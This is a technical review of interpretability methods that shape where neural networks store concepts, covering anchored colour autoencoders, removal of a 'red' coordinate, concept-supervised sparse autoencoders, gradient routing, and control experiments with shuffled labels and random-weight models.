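Fraser and Wielopolski tried two ways to remove red. While the network is running, *suppression* subtracts the part of the latent vector *z* that points along *v*. Its strength depends on max(0, *z* · *v*), so it does not affect colours on the side opposite *v*. *Weight ablation* permanently deletes the first coordinate by setting to zero all the weights that produce or use it. The program then rescales the remaining vector to length 1.

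They trained 60 models of each of two designs. The *anchored* design has four latent coordinates and only the terms that attract. The *isolated* design has five and adds repulsion. For the model they selected from each set, the table shows how much the mean squared error rose from a starting value of 0.00:

| Colour | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: ablation | Isolated: suppression | Isolated: ablation |
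|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An error of 0.28 means the decoder no longer reproduces red. Returning middle grey for pure red would give an error of 0.25, and returning black would give 0.33. Fraser and Wielopolski call 0.25 a theoretical bound, but it is only the error for one plausible output, and the measured 0.28 exceeds it. For ablation they expected 0.33, the average error if the decoder returned a random colour.

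The table shows a surprising result for the anchored model: deleting the "red" coordinate damaged cyan as much as red. The model's plot is very tidy, with the vivid colours in a wheel and red exactly where the anchor term put it. But cyan is opposite red on the wheel, near −1 on the same axis, so the decoder also depends on that coordinate to reconstruct cyan. Suppression leaves cyan intact only because it acts just on red's side of zero.

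The plot is accurate and shows cyan at the opposite end of the axis from red, but a reader could wrongly assume that the axis represents only red. A plot shows where the inputs lie, but not what the decoder uses each coordinate for. The wheel didn't cause the loss of cyan, since a model with only the anchor term for red also lost it, with an error of 0.25.

The isolated model solves the problem, but the repulsion terms may not be the only reason. According to the project's lab notes in *Experiment 2.9*, adding only an anti-anchor term to the earlier design kept colours away from the direction opposite red, but ablation then removed far more than red. The next version also had more latent coordinates and deeper networks. The published isolated model has a fifth coordinate and two hidden layers instead of one, so the comparison in the table doesn't separate the effect of the repulsion terms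 from the effect of the larger network. Training the larger network without those terms would show how much they contribute.

The two models in the table are also among the best of their 60. Fraser and Wielopolski scored selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the intervention. The score, R², is the share of the variation in error that the similarity explains. They chose the model with the highest score from those that offered the best trade-offs with reconstruction and organisation:

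| Intervention | Average R² over 60 models | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, anchored design | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Ablation, isolated design | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.98 |

Suppression is reliable from seed to seed, but a researcher who trained one isolated model could easily get a less selective deletion. The ablation score also assumes that error rises with the cube of similarity. Fraser and Wielopolski observed this relationship before they explained it, and their explanation is tentative, whereas for suppression they had an argument for expecting the square. Even when the effect is selective, colours similar to red, which the table leaves out, also lose accuracy, and the more similar they are, the more they lose.

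In another experiment they didn't anchor any single colour but kept the loss term that confines vivid colours to the first two coordinates. Deleting both coordinates raised the error for red, lime, cyan and purple by 0.16 to 0.33 and left black, grey and white intact. The method can therefore reserve a plane for a concept that doesn't fit on a line, such as hue.

### Supervised SAE units and masked gradients

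Anchoring shapes a network while it learns its task. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, add labels to an SAE that they fit to a finished image classifier. Some of its units, the *concept tokens*, stand for concepts that the researcher names in advance, such as "beard" or "eyes". Each has a score, *s*, for whether the concept is present, and a mask, *m*, for where it is in the image. The training loss for this part is

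λ₁‖*S* − *s*‖² + λ₂‖*M* − *m*‖² + λ₃‖*W*‖₁

where *S* and *M* are the correct score and mask, which other AI models supply. The last term is the sum of the absolute values of some of the encoder's weights, and it encourages each concept to draw on only a few parts of the classifier's activations. Once this part is trained, Ding and colleagues freeze it and train 36 *free tokens* on whatever it fails to reconstruct, with an ordinary sparsity penalty. This order keeps the free tokens from taking over the named concepts.

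Ding and colleagues tested whether the concept tokens mainly hold information about their concepts. They used only facial concepts and divided the reconstruction error in the background by the error on the face. The ratio was 1.40 to 1.47 in three layers of the classifier, compared with about 1.0 for an older method, so the tokens hold more about faces than about backgrounds. But the team trained the tokens with masks showing where each concept is, while the older method had only yes-or-no labels, so the result mostly shows that the extra supervision had its intended effect.

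*Gradient routing* controls where a network stores information by blocking some of the corrections that training sends back through it. The network's calculations stay the same, and the loss doesn't specify a target position. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with a latent vector of 32 numbers on handwritten digits. Images of 0 to 4 could change the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16.

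Cloud and colleagues then trained a new decoder on the bottom half alone. It rebuilt images of 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly the same whatever the image, so the bottom half held almost no information about those digits. This is a strict test because features that an autoencoder learns from one group of digits normally work for the other group too. The masks were only partly responsible for the separation, since Cloud and colleagues also added a sparsity penalty to make the two halves specialise.

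The same test would suit the colour models. A new decoder given only the first coordinate of the anchored model should be able to distinguish cyan from grey. This would reveal the shared coordinate before anyone deleted it.

Cloud and colleagues also applied routing to a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", they let training corrections pass through only one coordinate of the *residual stream*, the vector that every layer reads and adds to, in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output vectors for "California", "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were among those most closely aligned with that coordinate, although they had routed only "California". Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California. Routing a few labelled examples thus also affected related concepts, which helps when labels are incomplete but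 makes it harder to delete one concept alone.

### What a shaped space is evidence of

Fraser and Wielopolski chose to put red at one end of the first axis, so a plot of an anchored model with red there shows that training met the penalty, not how networks represent colour in general. They also imposed the plane of the colour wheel because, according to *Experiment 2.5*, another of the project's lab notes, the wheel is easy to interpret. No loss term specified the order of the hues around the wheel, so that order is more informative, but it isn't very surprising given that neighbouring hues have similar red, green and blue values.

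Testing whether the network depends on the imposed position requires an intervention. An anchor term doesn't prevent the network from keeping a second copy of the concept elsewhere. In the colour models, the trained decoder could no longer rebuild red after ablation, so it had no usable second copy. A new decoder might still find traces of red. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that red inputs may produce unusually short vectors before the rescaling step, which could reveal that something is missing.

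The plot is even weaker evidence if a researcher fits a separate autoencoder to a finished model's activation vectors. Suppose the vectors are for the seven days of the week, and a penalty pulls each labelled day towards its place on a ring in calendar order. The ring will appear as long as the encoder can tell the days apart. A ring will also appear if the labels put the days in alphabetical order, and the decoder can still rebuild the original vectors equally well. The plot shows that the day can be extracted from the vectors, which a linear probe would show too, but it provides no evidence that the model arranges the days in a ring.

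Even a successful intervention wouldn't show how the model arranges the days. If we move a latent vector from Monday's place to Saturday's, decode it and put the result back into the model, the model should behave as if the day were Saturday. This works even on the alphabetical ring, where Saturday comes right after Monday, because the decoder has learned which vector belongs at each place. The intervention shows that the model uses the decoded information. To learn the arrangement, we have to examine the original vectors without imposing an order, as Engels and colleagues did for the weekday ring.

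### Shuffled labels and untrained models

A flexible encoder can fit many labels by memorising examples. To measure this, a researcher can reassign the labels at random and repeat the whole training with the same penalty, weights and number of labels. Each text should keep its random label throughout, because otherwise the encoder has nothing consistent to memorise and the true labels will outperform the control too easily. Suppose the penalty pulls legal texts towards an anchor. If the randomly labelled texts reach the anchor as reliably as the legal ones did, the plot of the training data is not evidence that the encoder learned the concept. A comparison on new texts is more useful, because true labels should still predict which of them land near the anchor, while shuffled labels should do no better than chance.

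Passing this test shows that the activation vectors contain the concept, but the concept may already have been easy to read from the input. Comparing with an untrained model helps to check this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, which makes the comparison fairer than using a model's original starting weights.

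For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the feature. It then had to use the description to tell tokens correctly marked as activating the feature from incorrectly marked ones. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model but were further apart in the smaller ones. Scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

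A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it still responds consistently to the same word. A feature that is active only on "court" gets a good score whether or not the model has learned anything about law. Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models mostly continued to respond to only one or a few. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on the usual scores, but they don't show that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

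The same control works for an autoencoder with an anchor term. The researcher fits the autoencoder to activation vectors from a randomised copy of the model, using the same texts and true labels. If new legal texts still gather at the anchor, their vocabulary is enough to explain the result. If they gather there only when the vectors come from the trained model, training has made the concept easier to extract.

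### From colour models to transformers

Developers already train some large language models with loss terms for concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, whose main training included concept, reconstruction and independence losses. At most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each of its output scores, so each score can be traced to at most 160 concepts. Its training shows that such loss terms are practical at scale, but doesn't test anchoring, which gives a concept a fixed position.

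Fraser began testing anchoring in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in 2026. Manifund's *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a funding page with his progress reports, describes small models that learn to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". The models receive colours only as words, not as red, green or blue values. He ran six anchoring experiments and recorded the methods and hypotheses before each one.

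The anchor term alone put red in the right place but pulled all the other colours towards it. Adding an anti-subspace term largely corrected this, and colours less like red then aligned less with the anchor. The anti-subspace term's strength had to change during training, while the anchor term worked with a constant weight. The labels marked whole equations without showing which word was red, so Fraser made the anchor term focus on whichever position in the equation was already closest to the anchor, and this was enough to locate the red word. The models still mixed colours about as accurately as before.

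These results show that anchoring can position a concept in a small transformer, but Fraser had not yet tested what happens when red is suppressed or deleted in one. That test is harder to pass in a transformer than in the autoencoder, where the decoder receives everything through one latent vector. A transformer passes information between layers and between words by several routes, so it might recover red from another route.

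According to the funding page, anchoring's main advantage is that researchers can calculate the side effects of removing a concept before they remove it. The results from the colour autoencoders only partly support this. The calculation worked well for suppression, but the researchers wrongly expected an anti-anchor term alone to protect cyan, and they found the pattern of errors after ablation by measuring it.
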